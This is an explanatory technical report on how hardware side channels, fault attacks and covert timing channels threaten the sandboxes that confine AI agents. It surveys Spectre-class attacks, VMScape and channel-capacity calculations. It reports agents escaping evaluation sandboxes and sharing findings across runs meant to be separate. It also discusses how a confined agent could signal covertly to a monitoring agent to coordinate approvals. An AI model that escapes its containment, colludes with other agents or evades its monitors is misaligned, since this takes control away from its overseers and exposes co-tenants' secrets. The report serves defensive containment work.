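# Microarchitectural side channels and fault attacks as containment risks for AI agents

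## How AI agents are isolated, and what hardware they still share

Microarchitectural attacks read or corrupt a computer's data through the internal workings of its chips, and they don't require a software bug. A processor's microarchitecture is the internal machinery that programs never address directly, such as the caches that hold recently used data and the predictors that estimate what a program will do next. Two programs that an operating system keeps strictly apart may still share these caches and predictors. Cryptographers have studied the consequences since the 1990s. These attacks now matter for AI as well, because companies let language models write and run code on shared machines and rely on isolation software to keep that code away from everything else there.

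An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that carries out the model's requests. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* explains that the model proposes an action, such as running some tests, and ordinary application code checks the proposal, sets up an environment and runs the command there. The output goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. Often nobody reads the code before it runs. It may pull in a software package that the model chose, or follow an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page for the agent to find (prompt injection). *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) concludes that operators have to treat the agent as potentially malicious and enforce their rules from outside it, because training a model to behave does not guarantee that it will.

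The usual means of enforcing rules from outside the agent is a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent's code runs. For example, a coding agent might repair software for one customer of a cloud company. Its sandbox runs on a physical machine, called the host, which might also run an unrelated customer's payment service that signs transactions with a secret key. The agent and the payment service are both tenants of the host, and neither customer has any reason to trust the other's code. Running on the same hardware in this way is called co-residency.

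### The layers of a sandbox

In the simplest arrangement, the agent's commands run as ordinary processes on the host, with hardly any sandboxing. Each process has its own private memory, but all of them depend on one kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start programs and send network traffic. A process that exploits a bug in the kernel can take over the machine. Running agents this way is still the usual practice on personal computers. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for Apple's Macs, reports, based on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents run them without any sandbox.

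A container limits what a process can see and use. In a July 2026 talk reported by the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj explained that Linux namespaces hide other processes, files and networks, control groups cap processor time and memory, and a filter can block selected requests to the kernel. Containers still share the host's kernel, however. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, rules out standard containers for any agent that executes generated code, because one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape.

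A user-space kernel puts a second, smaller kernel between the application and the host's kernel. The best-known example is Google's gVisor. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, a component named the Sentry intercepts every request the application would have made to the host's kernel and answers it with its own code. The Sentry itself may make only a small set of requests to the host. Applications still share the host's kernel, but an attacker would normally have to break the Sentry first and then the kernel.

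With a microVM, the agent gets a kernel to itself. A hypervisor, the software that divides a host into virtual machines and keeps them apart, gives each guest its own operating system and a few virtual devices. An agent that seizes its guest's kernel has seized only its own guest. Bhardwaj argued in his talk that microVMs are the clear winners for agents, since the software routes out then shrink to the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machine and the emulated devices. He did not call escape impossible. (Within weeks OpenAI's models did get out of an evaluation environment, by way of a flawed package server that the company had deliberately connected to the sandboxes.)

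Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this arrangement as a service. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, its agent service gives each user session its own microVM for up to eight hours by default, then destroys the microVM and wipes its memory. Under AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, the customer is responsible for prompt injection and for whatever code runs inside the microVM, while AWS is responsible for isolation "at the hardware level". So the customer whose agent runs beside the payment service can do little about the hardware they share, apart from choosing a different kind of machine.

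A dedicated host serves only one customer, so other customers' workloads do not run on it. It does not separate the customer's own agents from each other, and a company that runs thousands of agents may care just as much about that separation.

Every isolation layer short of a dedicated host leaves an agent sharing hardware with other tenants. gVisor's documentation states that hardware side channels may be open to any code on a system, "native, sandboxed, or virtualized", and that gVisor relies on the host for protection against them. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023), in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, tested Firecracker, the microVM software that AWS wrote for its own services. They ran known attacks inside and outside Firecracker and found that the virtual machine added almost no protection beyond that provided by the host and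 guest kernels and the chip maker's updates. AWS agreed, but said that additional measures kept its actual services unaffected. The tests used one older Intel server chip, so the detailed results may not carry over to current machines. The general limitation still applies, because a microVM separates kernels and these leaks arise in the hardware below them.

### Caches, prediction and memory

A processor can calculate much faster than main memory, or DRAM, can deliver data from its separate chips. Processors therefore keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast stores on the processor itself, because programs often use the same data again soon. Reading from DRAM takes dozens of times longer than reading from the nearest cache. Each core, or independent calculating unit on the chip, usually has its own small first-level cache and larger second-level cache, and groups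 of cores share a bigger last-level cache.

Processors also use prediction to avoid waiting at branches, the many points where a program's next step depends on a condition ("if the password is right, continue"). The processor often reaches a branch before it has evaluated the condition, so it guesses from past behaviour which way the program will go and works ahead. A correct guess saves time, but after a wrong one the processor discards the work and the program never receives the result. This discarded work is called transient execution, and it can leave traces, such as data loaded into a cache. The Spectre attacks exploit those traces.

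Both techniques make the speed of a step depend on what ran before it, and on shared hardware some of that earlier work belongs to someone else. More generally, Gruss explains in his doctoral thesis, *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017), that processors optimise based on the data they handle, its location and how often programs use it, so anyone who can observe the effects of an optimisation can infer its cause.

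Giving every tenant separate hardware would leave some of it idle. AWS designed Firecracker to run thousands of small tasks on one machine and to let them claim more total processor time and memory than the machine has, since most tasks are idle most of the time. Simultaneous multithreading also gets more use out of the hardware by letting one core work on two jobs at once. Weissman and colleagues cite a loss of up to 30% of computing power from switching it off, which means up to 30% fewer customers served for a provider that packs many onto each server. They expect most such providers to leave it on unless the provider says otherwise.

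How much the agent and the payment service share therefore depends on where the host's scheduler places them.

| Placement of the two jobs | The core's own caches, predictors and buffers | Last-level cache | Memory chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one core at the same moment | Shared simultaneously | Shared | Shared |
| On one core in turns | Shared one after the other | Shared | Shared |
| On different cores of one chip | Separate | Shared in some cases | Usually shared |

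Real services occupy different rows of this table. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* states that its ordinary rented virtual machines keep their cores for as long as they run, which puts them in the bottom row. Some sizes still share a last-level cache with other customers. Machines in a cheaper class take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears the previous tenant's traces at each switch. According to Weissman and colleagues, Lambda, the AWS service for short tasks on Firecracker, also works in turns, with multithreading off. AWS promises that customers never share pages of memory, the blocks in which an operating system allocates it. That promise covers the pages' contents, but different customers' pages can still be next to each other on the same memory chip. This could allow Rowhammer, a fault in which heavy use of one row of memory changes bits in neighboring rows.

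### Three kinds of attack and the harm each can do

A side channel is an unintended effect, such as timing, that reveals a victim's data without the victim's cooperation. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists running time, memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions as effects an attacker might observe. AWS gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one. A guess that starts correctly takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who times enough guesses can work out the password character by character.

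The harm here is reading another tenant's data. On the shared host, the agent would measure how the payment service's activity changes the speed of the agent's own programs. If that activity depends on the service's signing key, the timings carry information about the key, even though the agent never gains access to the service's memory. If the agent recovered the key, whoever controls the agent could forge payments from anywhere. Nothing on the host would look unusual, because the agent would only have run programs and timed them.

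A fault attack makes hardware compute or store a wrong value. According to Gruss, the attacker does this by pushing a component to the edge of its specified operating range or beyond it. For a long time this required tools and physical access, and Gruss dates the first practical software-only fault attack, Rowhammer, to 2014. *FIPAC* (2021), a proposed defence for Arm processors, lists later software attacks that manipulate a chip's voltage and clock settings, though a guest in a microVM does not normally control those settings.

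The effect of a wrong value depends on where it is stored. On the shared host, it might corrupt one of the payment service's records or crash the service. A changed bit in the tables that determine which memory belongs to whom, or in a record of privileges, would be much worse, because the agent could then gain access that the hypervisor never granted and take over the host and everything running on it. Faults can also disclose secrets. *FIPAC* describes attacks that used software to disturb computations deliberately and recover encryption keys from them.

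The third kind is the covert channel, an unintended path by which two cooperating parties exchange data that policy forbids them to exchange. Under NIST's glossary entry *covert channel*, neither party exceeds its access authorizations. A covert channel can use the same physical effect as a side channel. One tenant signals by keeping the shared hardware busy or leaving it idle, and the other detects the difference. This is much easier than spying, because a willing sender can repeat the message and choose the clearest signal available. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* already dealt with programs that leak data they have legitimately received in 1973.

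A covert channel could let two agents on the same hardware coordinate what they report, even if they have no permitted connection. The second agent might belong to a stranger, or one company might run both and use the second to check the first one's work. Agents have already done something similar in software. *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* (Cloud Native Now, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents used a shared package server to leave discoveries for each other during evaluation runs that were meant to be separate. Removing such a server does not close the channels in the processor. *Airlock* puts the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines that the hardware protects from each other and from the host. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent colluding with the host could still signal through microarchitectural channels or contention for shared resources.

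### The attacker

The attacker here is the agent itself or a person who steers it, either through prompt injection or as the customer who set it to work. The attacker can run programs it chooses inside the agent's guest, measure how long they take, and retry for as long as the session lasts. It has no administrator rights on the host and no physical access to the machine.

On a shared host, a compromised agent that runs its own code can do whatever a hostile neighbour can, although *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, treats the two as separate adversaries. Weissman and colleagues distinguish a malicious tenant's attacks on other tenants from its attacks on the host's kernel and hypervisor. They assume that the attacker does not control the kernel of its own guest. *Airlock* assumes that it does, which seems the safer assumption given how readily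 agents have broken out of software confinement in 2026.

An attacker with physical access to a machine can measure the power a chip draws or the radio waves it gives off, and can disturb the chip with voltage spikes, extreme temperatures or light. Gruss lists attacks of each sort. Data centres keep such attackers out with locks and guards, and *Airlock* leaves physical attacks out of its scope. Locks and guards don't hinder an agent, because its operator already lets it run code on the machine, and software-based attacks require nothing more.

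Unlike the thief, the agent can't choose its victim, because the cloud company's scheduler decides which jobs share a host. *Cascade* (2026), a study of combined software and hardware attacks on AI systems, assumes that the attacker's job is already running on the target's host. For an agent that wants one particular payment service's key, getting onto that host is a large part of the attack. It is a much smaller part if the agent would settle for any neighbour's secrets, and eight hours is a long time to spend beside one. In a cluster where a single company runs many copies of the same agent, the neighbour is quite likely to be another copy, so two agents that want to exchange messages may end up on the same host without arranging it.

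## Timing channels and how much they can carry

A program whose permitted outputs are controlled can still signal through its use of processor time, memory and disks, because other programs on the machine can notice how much it uses. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service, which is a program that somebody else wrote. The confinement problem is to let the service do its work without leaking any of the data to the service's owner. Lampson noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves the customer with no evidence.

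Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious. The service might write the data to a file its owner can read, or send the owner a message. It might also hide a few bits in the amount of its bill, which the owner has to see. The hardest case was a service that varies how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program running at the same time can detect performance rising and falling. Lampson expected this signal to be noisy and perhaps very slow. But codes from information theory can get the data through reliably, however small the effect on performance, as long as it isn't zero.

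Lampson considered forbidding a confined program to call any other program, but rejected this as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak data. He proposed letting the customer decide in advance what the bill and the resource use will look like, and having the operating system enforce that, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. He admitted that this could use a lot of computing resources. If the customer is willing to accept some leakage, a less demanding option is to limit the channel's capacity, which is the most data it can carry per second.

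### Storage channels and timing channels

The US government later took up the cheaper option for computers that handle classified data. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) distinguishes two kinds of covert channel. In a storage channel, one process changes something the system stores and another process reads it, directly or indirectly. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of a resource, which changes the response times another process observes.

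In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls that he first encountered a storage channel just after proving mathematically that a secure operating-system kernel satisfied its formal model. A colleague explained that a process with access to secrets could use up the disk quota, and a process without access could detect this. The proof was correct, but the model did not include filling the disk as a way to send information.

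Gligor concedes that storage and timing channels do not differ fundamentally in theory. In practice, they call for different remedies. Designers can often remove a storage channel by changing what the operating system reports or by giving each user a separate quota. Timing channels that come from shared processors, memory and the connections between them exist regardless of how the operating system is specified, and Gligor considers some of them impractical even to audit. Giving each processor its own cache doesn't remove these timing channels, because the processors still compete for memory.

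### When the confined program is an agent

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting a channel's capacity may not limit the harm if the parties at each end are capable agents. Suppose a channel can carry one bit of a medical record. An ordinary leaky program doesn't choose which bit it leaks, so that bit is probably worthless. An agent that understands the record could choose to send a bit that indicates whether the patient has a particular diagnosis.

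The receiver has to know which question the bit answers. According to Schroeder de Witt, the two agents share enough background knowledge that the same question stands out to both, much as two people who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station. They therefore don't need any of the channel's capacity to agree on a question.

The argument assumes that the data contain a short, damaging fact, that both agents would pick it out, and that the remaining channel can carry it. Schroeder de Witt accepts that the classical reasoning still holds if the sender is not strategic, if the parties lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or if the capacity is too small for even the most harmful fact. It also often holds when the harm is spread over a large amount of data, because a small leak then does little damage.

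This argument seems logically sound, and Schroeder de Witt acknowledges an existing literature that values leaks by their usefulness to an adversary. Whether independent agents can settle on compatible covert schemes is an open empirical question. The paper cites studies in which language models coordinate without communicating, but it describes the evidence for such schemes as preliminary and says that success appears to depend on shared artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge. Copies of one model presumably have an advantage here. OpenAI's agents have already exchanged findings through a shared server, though that was a software channel with ample capacity.

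### Getting next to a victim in the cloud

Hardware channels need both parties on the same machine, so early cloud studies started with how to place an attacker's virtual machine alongside its target. Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, trace the subject back to Ristenpart and colleagues, who rented virtual machines from Amazon, got them placed beside their targets and ran side-channel attacks from them. Ristenpart also co-wrote *Cross-VM Side Channels and Their Use to Extract Private Keys* (2012). A later paper, *Hello from the Other Side*, ran SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote machines, over a covert channel through processor caches in the cloud. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) still cites both.

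Those attacks became less practical over time. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) explains that one family of them needed attacker and victim to share pages of memory, which cloud companies no longer allow between customers. A 2015 attack recovered encryption keys on Amazon's cloud without shared pages, but it took a long time and relied on a cache design that Intel has since dropped from its server chips. Cloud jobs have also become shorter and the machines noisier. By the time of the 2024 paper, AWS had dismissed this class of cache attack as impractical in a security document.

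Zhao and colleagues then carried out such an attack on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service for short jobs. Their container monitored the last-level cache of a host it shared with a victim container that was signing data. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns enough bits of these numbers over several signatures can work out the signing key. The researchers tried 52 pairs of containers and found a signal in 47. In those 47, they recovered a median of 81% of the secret number's bits, with about 3% of the recovered bits wrong. The attack took 19 seconds on average. The most demanding form of one preparatory step would have taken at least 14.6 hours with existing methods, but the new methods completed it in 2.4 minutes, so an attack judged impractical may soon become practical.

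The payment service from the earlier example would not necessarily be vulnerable to this attack. Zhao and colleagues targeted a deprecated version of a cryptographic library whose memory accesses depend on the secret, and code without that dependence would not leak in this way. The 19 seconds also exclude the time needed to get onto the victim's host.

Getting onto the same machine as a victim can be cheap. Shao and colleagues opened two accounts on Microsoft's Azure Functions, one as the victim and one as the attacker. In each of five trials, the attacker landed on at least one of the victim's machines. Its 64 small applications reached 230 machines on average, and all the Azure experiments cost less than $25 in total. Success was easy to confirm because both accounts ran code that identified the host, which a real victim would not do for an attacker. Microsoft did not classify the finding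 as a vulnerability and replied that it already had defences against side channels. Customers who don't want to rely on those defences can rent a dedicated host, but for the small workload that Shao and colleagues priced, this costs at least $444 a month on Azure, compared with about $33 for the shared service.

Some providers pack tenants much more closely. Cloudflare Workers runs thousands of customers' code in a single process and relies on the JavaScript engine to separate them. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Cloudflare and the University of Edinburgh, describes a Spectre attack on the live service that read a login token from another worker that the researchers had set up. The attack leaked up to 12 bits a second with 99.16% accuracy, compared with 120 bits an hour for the best earlier attack. The researchers took their measurements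 at night, when the machine was quiet, and the attack became less successful as load rose. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness and has since added several defences, including memory protection that the processor enforces.

In *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in the laboratory whether ordinary containers, gVisor and several kinds of virtual machine leak information through the host's page cache, where the operating system keeps recently used parts of files. A file that one tenant has just read opens faster for the next. The researchers could detect this difference across every boundary they tested, as long as both tenants' storage ultimately went through the same cached files on the host. It largely disappeared when the virtual machines bypassed that cache or used a dedicated storage device. In a test with a WordPress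 site, the timings distinguished broad categories of user and administrator activity, which is far less than reading the site's data. Sandboxes with the same isolation software can therefore leak different amounts depending on how their disks are configured.

In all of these recent experiments, the researchers controlled the victim. There is very little public evidence that spies or criminals have used such channels. Millen reports that for years nobody would say whether any malicious party had tried, until Bob Morris answered only "Yes" at a workshop.

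### Calculating a channel's capacity

A channel's raw speed overstates what it can carry, because some of the symbols arrive wrong and the receiver doesn't know which ones. The simplest model is the binary symmetric channel. The sender transmits zeros and ones, and noise flips each of them independently with the same probability. The capacity is then

C = r(1 − H(e))

where C is the capacity in bits per second, r is the number of symbols sent per second and e is the probability that a symbol arrives wrong. H is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain the receiver remains about each symbol:

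H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

With no errors, H is 0 and every symbol carries a full bit. If half the symbols are wrong, H is 1 and the capacity is zero, because the receiver could do just as well by guessing.

Suppose a hypothetical channel sends 1,000 binary symbols a second and 10% of them arrive wrong. H(0.1) is about 0.469, so each symbol carries about 0.531 bits and the capacity is about 531 bits a second. This is less than the 900 symbols that arrive correctly each second because the receiver doesn't know which 100 are wrong, so the sender has to include enough redundancy for the receiver to find and correct them.

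A 256-bit encryption key would pass through this channel in about half a second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and would need about 480 years. The table also includes the Cloudflare attack. Treating its 12 bits a second as the raw rate gives a capacity of about 11 bits a second.

| What leaks | Invented channel, 531 bits/s | Cloudflare attack, about 11 bits/s |
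|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | 0.5 seconds | 23 seconds |
| A page of text (2,000 characters) | 30 seconds | 24 minutes |
| A terabyte of model weights | 480 years | 23,000 years |

These times are lower bounds. Real noise comes in bursts, the scheduler may move one party to another host, and the victim of a side channel does not add redundancy to help the attacker. The formula also leaves out the time needed to find a victim and set up the attack.

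Slow channels are therefore much more dangerous to keys, passwords and login tokens than to model weights. A credential is short, and whoever has it can use it elsewhere to obtain far more data than the channel could carry, whereas a small fraction of a model's weights is of little use to a thief. Agents need even less capacity to coordinate than to leak a key. If one agent is supposed to check another's work, a single bit that means "approve this" could be enough, a situation that worries Schroeder de Witt.

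For weights, the conclusion depends on the speed and number of channels. Moving a terabyte in a month would take about 3 million bits a second, nearly 6,000 times the capacity of the hypothetical channel. A thousand such channels working in parallel would need just under six months. Gligor warned in 1993 that analysing channels one at a time can understate the total when several senders and receivers work together, which could plausibly happen in a cluster running thousands of agents. But the agents would also need access to the weights, and there is no reason to put those in a coding agent's sandbox.

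Official limits on channel capacity have never accounted well for what leaks. According to Millen, the US Defense Department's criteria treated 100 bits a second as high because many computer terminals ran at that speed. Gligor reports that the criteria also recommended reducing channels to 1 bit a second where possible and ignoring those below 0.1. He found these numbers poorly justified and gave two counterexamples. A channel of 10,000 bits a second might be tolerable in a system that processes 10,000 satellite images, because it would leak fewer than 0.2% of them in an hour. But if a system generates 64-bit keys valid for eight hours, a channel of only 0.1 bits a second would leak a key in under 11 minutes. To protect such keys, he suggested a limit of 0.002 bits a second. NIST's catalogue of security controls still includes one for analysing covert channels and estimating their maximum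 bandwidth, but according to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, it is not in any of the standard baselines, even the one for high-impact systems.

### Removing clocks and making execution deterministic

Timing channels need a way to tell time, so one possible defence is to deny programs access to an accurate clock. Purdue University's lecture slides summarise an early version from Steven Lipner's *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), in which each program sees only a virtual time that depends on its own activity. Lipner was unsure that this could work, because users also have a sense of time from outside the system. He concluded that closing such channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. Fuzzy time, a milder measure, makes the system's clock randomly inaccurate, which reduces a channel's capacity but not to zero. Gligor cites a performance loss of only 5 to 6% on a VAX, a computer of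 that period.

Cloudflare has tried something close to Lipner's idea on a large scale. The clock its workers can read stops while they compute and advances only when they communicate with the outside. Workers also have no parallel threads or shared memory with which to build their own clock. Schwarzl and colleagues got around these restrictions by connecting to a separate program that could read a working clock. In their attack this program ran on the same machine as the worker, but in a separate test a timer more than 1,200 kilometres away was still accurate to within hundreds of microseconds. They conclude that nothing can prevent this as long as the attacker can connect to remote hosts. Most useful agents need at least some outside connections.

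Some writers on AI safety favour a stronger measure, fully deterministic execution, in which a program's output depends only on its code and inputs. Blockchains already require this of their programs because many computers must reach exactly the same result. An agent that ran in a deterministic sandbox beside the payment service for eight hours would produce the same output as on an empty machine, so its output would contain no information about the service. Doing the same for machine learning would also require deterministic GPU calculations, which supporters consider feasible with little overhead.

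If the hardware works correctly and all the inputs are fixed in advance, the argument holds. Sceptics reply that any leftover nondeterminism, including hardware errors, might serve as a crude clock. Using memory errors this way is conjecture, and error correction would make it harder. Inputs are a more immediate problem, because an agent that browses the web or waits for another program receives data whose content and order depend on real time. Determinism therefore suits self-contained calculations much better than the agents that companies mostly want to run.

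Determinism also restricts only what an agent can receive through a timing channel. A deterministic agent still uses the processor and memory more heavily at some moments than at others, and a neighbour with an ordinary clock can observe this. A deterministic sandbox might keep the agent from learning the payment service's key, but it would not stop the agent from signalling to a third tenant on the host a secret it had legitimately received. To prevent that, the operator would have to make every possible listener deterministic as well, or fix the agent's use of the hardware in advance, as Lampson proposed.

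## Spectre-class leaks across virtual machines

Careful programming can prevent the kind of cache attack that recovered a signing key on Google Cloud Run, but it is not enough against transient execution attacks, which can also leak data that the victim's software handles correctly.

Schwarzl and Pedersen, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, compare a processor that guesses wrongly and discards its work to a hiker who takes the wrong fork and turns back, leaving footprints in the mud. The processor usually leaves traces in the cache, where a program can detect them by timing its own memory accesses. If a secret determined what the discarded work loaded, the timing reveals part of the secret.

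### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre attacks exploit the victim's own code. Suppose the payment service checks that a record number is valid before it looks up the record. If the processor wrongly predicts that the number is valid, it may read data outside the list of records before the check finishes. The service's code is correct and never returns that data, but the read changes the contents of the cache.

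That example involves a yes-or-no decision, whereas Spectre version 2 concerns branches whose destination the program calculates as it runs. The processor predicts the destination from earlier ones, so if two tenants share a predictor, one tenant's activity can influence where the processor jumps next while running the other's code. Most recent attacks are of this type.

In a Meltdown-type attack, the attacker's own program tries to read data it isn't permitted to access, and the permission check takes effect too late to stop the processor from using that data in transient execution. The victim's code doesn't have to do anything wrong, even briefly. The flaw is a defect in particular chips, and manufacturers can correct it in new designs. Spectre is much harder to remove because it comes from prediction, which no manufacturer wants to give up.

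Researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown in 2018, along with L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), a Meltdown-type flaw that was especially serious for cloud companies. On affected Intel chips, L1TF let a virtual machine read data from its core's first-level cache, no matter whose data it was. Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025) says the 2018 flaws caused a lot of angst, but people had since come to see them as relatively harmless.

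### What the patches do

Software patches can limit how much one tenant's activity affects another, though they can't change how a chip predicts. For example, they can flush the branch predictor, making the processor discard its stored predictions before it runs another tenant's code. Flushing takes time, and the processor then has to build predictions for the next program from scratch. Newer Intel chips can keep a guest's predictions separate from the host's, which avoids some flushing. Chip makers deliver some fixes as updates to microcode, the processor's internal control program.

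Another approach is to leave the guests' memory out of the hypervisor's address space, which is its map of the memory it can use. An attacker who misdirects the hypervisor then can't make it load that memory. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues describe this as greatly reducing exposure with little slowdown. However, deciding which data counts as secret is difficult, and the hypervisor's own data has to stay in the map regardless.

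Complete fixes can slow a system too much to be practical. A complete software fix for L1TF would require turning off the hardware feature that efficiently translates virtual machines' memory addresses. Cloud companies instead clear the first-level cache at certain switches into a guest and avoid running mutually untrusted guests on the same core at the same time. This stops one guest from directly reading another's data, but the hypervisor can still run on the same core as a guest. Linux developers doubted that anyone could exploit this in practice.

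Patches slow some chips more than others. In 2025, researchers measured the fixes for another Intel flaw, Branch Privilege Injection. According to the results quoted by coercitiv in *Massive security hole in CPU's incoming?*, a hardware forum discussion, the microcode update slowed one generation of chips by up to 2.7%, while alternative software fixes caused slowdowns of 1.6% to 8.3%, depending on the chip. These losses are modest for one machine, but they affect a provider's whole fleet, and the slowdowns from successive patches can add up.

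### From one program to another, or to the kernel

Some recent attacks cross boundaries within a single operating system. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (2024) describes an attack that leaks data from one process to another on two Intel core designs, Golden Cove and Raptor Cove. The operating system flushed the branch predictor between processes, but a bug in Intel's microcode left some predictions in place.

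Other attacks let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. Branch Target Reuse, which the VUSec group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam published in September 2026, exploits just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which translate code into the processor's own instructions while a program runs. Browsers, language systems and the Linux kernel all use them. A JIT compiler can put new code in memory that held old code. The processor runs the new code correctly, but its predictor may still hold a prediction about the old code. The processor can then briefly work ahead from a point where the new code was never meant to start.

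The researchers built two complete attacks on the Linux kernel. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) reports a leak of 8 bytes per second on modern Intel processors with all enabled protections in place. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) adds that the attack worked on Ubuntu 24.04 in its default configuration and took three to five minutes to extract the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can use to check guesses. The attacker only needed to be able to run a program on the machine. The attack went through the kernel compiler, which is part of the sandboxing machinery because it also handles the filters that containers use to block requests to the kernel.

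In *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, Kovacs (2026) lists processors from all three companies as affected. The evidence is uneven across software. Kershaw (2026) writes in *This Week In Security* that the researchers succeeded against all three compilers they examined, but VUSec describes complete attacks only on the kernel. For Firefox, VUSec built a partial demonstration and estimated a leak of tens of bytes a second. In Oracle's GraalVM, the system's background activity erased the old predictions before the researchers could use them, though they think better timing might overcome this.

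The chip makers replied that software should use the processors' existing way to flush predictions. Oracle and the Linux developers have deployed fixes. Linux now flushes the predictor on all cores when its compiler reuses memory in this way, and it tries to avoid such reuse. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64507* (2026) dates the published kernel fix to July, two months before the researchers announced the attack. The slowdown should be small for programs that rarely install new filters, but a host that constantly starts and stops sandboxes might flush more often.

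Interrupt Injection, an attack that MIT researchers published in August 2026, also reads kernel memory. It exploits the short gap between when the kernel cleans the branch predictor and when it relies on the predictor. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack reads 5.47 bytes a second at 91.97% accuracy on AMD's Zen 2 processors with the default protections on. The researchers told both chip makers in February. According to Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026), both confirmed the behaviour, but only AMD saw a need for a patch. Linux developers also produced a patch.

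What an agent gains from reading kernel memory depends on its sandbox. An agent in a container could read its neighbours' data, because they all share the host's kernel. An agent in a microVM could read only the memory of its own guest kernel. It might find credentials there that its operator meant to keep from it, but it would learn nothing about the payment service.

### VMScape: from guest to host

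VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, is an attack from a guest virtual machine on its host. A Linux hypervisor usually has two parts: KVM, which runs in the host's kernel, and a separate program, often QEMU, which runs as an ordinary process on the host and emulates the guest's disks and other devices. Earlier patches protected KVM against a guest's influence on the branch predictor but left QEMU exposed.

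Linux already protected ordinary processes by clearing the predictor when the processor switched from one process to another. But the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* explains that QEMU can start running after its guest pauses without such a switch. Linux's protection missed this case, so QEMU could run with predictions that the guest had influenced.

The attacker in the demonstration was an ordinary user inside the guest, and the host ran unmodified software in its default configuration. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor, and found and extracted a disk encryption key within 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes). Daily Security Review's *VMScape Attack Bypasses Hypervisor Isolation on AMD and Intel CPUs* gives an overall success rate of 43%, with 98.7% of the leaked bytes correct. An attacker who fails can presumably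 try again, so the 43% success rate gives little protection if the agent has hours to keep trying.

This demonstration extracted a key that the host held on behalf of the attacker's own guest. It didn't read a neighbour's memory, because QEMU normally runs as a separate process for each virtual machine. The leak still matters for agents, since an operator might keep a disk key or a credential on the host precisely because the guest isn't trusted. The Linux documentation also warns that an ordinary user in a guest might be able to use the hypervisor to attack that guest's kernel.

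The paper's abstract, reproduced by Semiconductor Engineering, lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake as affected processors. Linux developers also list some older Intel server generations, Intel's Alder Lake and later chips, and a family of processors from the Chinese maker Hygon. The developers list a chip if they consider it exposed to some version of the problem, even if no one has carried out the full attack on it.

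The researchers reported VMScape in June 2025, and the major Linux distributions have since released patches. TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data* reports that AMD issued a security brief and planned to address it in software. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing protections can address it and that Intel engineers were working with Linux developers to apply them. For hypervisors other than KVM, such as VMware's and Microsoft's, the researchers trusted that the chip makers had passed on the warning and that the vendors had acted.

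The Linux patch flushes the predictor before QEMU runs, but only if a guest has run since the last flush. Linux Journal's *VMScape* reports a slowdown of about 1% for light work and 5% or more for work with heavy input and output. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300*, the difference arises because the workloads that switch most often between the guest and the host program slow down the most. An agent that constantly reads and writes files through emulated devices could therefore slow down more than one that mostly calculates, which should lose very little speed.

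Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* notes that a full flush works on all affected Intel chips but that other methods may be faster on particular generations. A set of Linux patches proposed in April 2026 would clear only the record of recent branches on newer Intel processors, instead of every prediction (Patchew, 2026).

### L1TF Reloaded: from guest to guest

The 2025 attack on Google Cloud by Hertogh and colleagues, most of them also at VUSec, is the most relevant to the agent and the payment service. It read one virtual machine's memory from another. They called it L1TF Reloaded because it revived the 2018 flaw on hosts that already had the standard protections against it.

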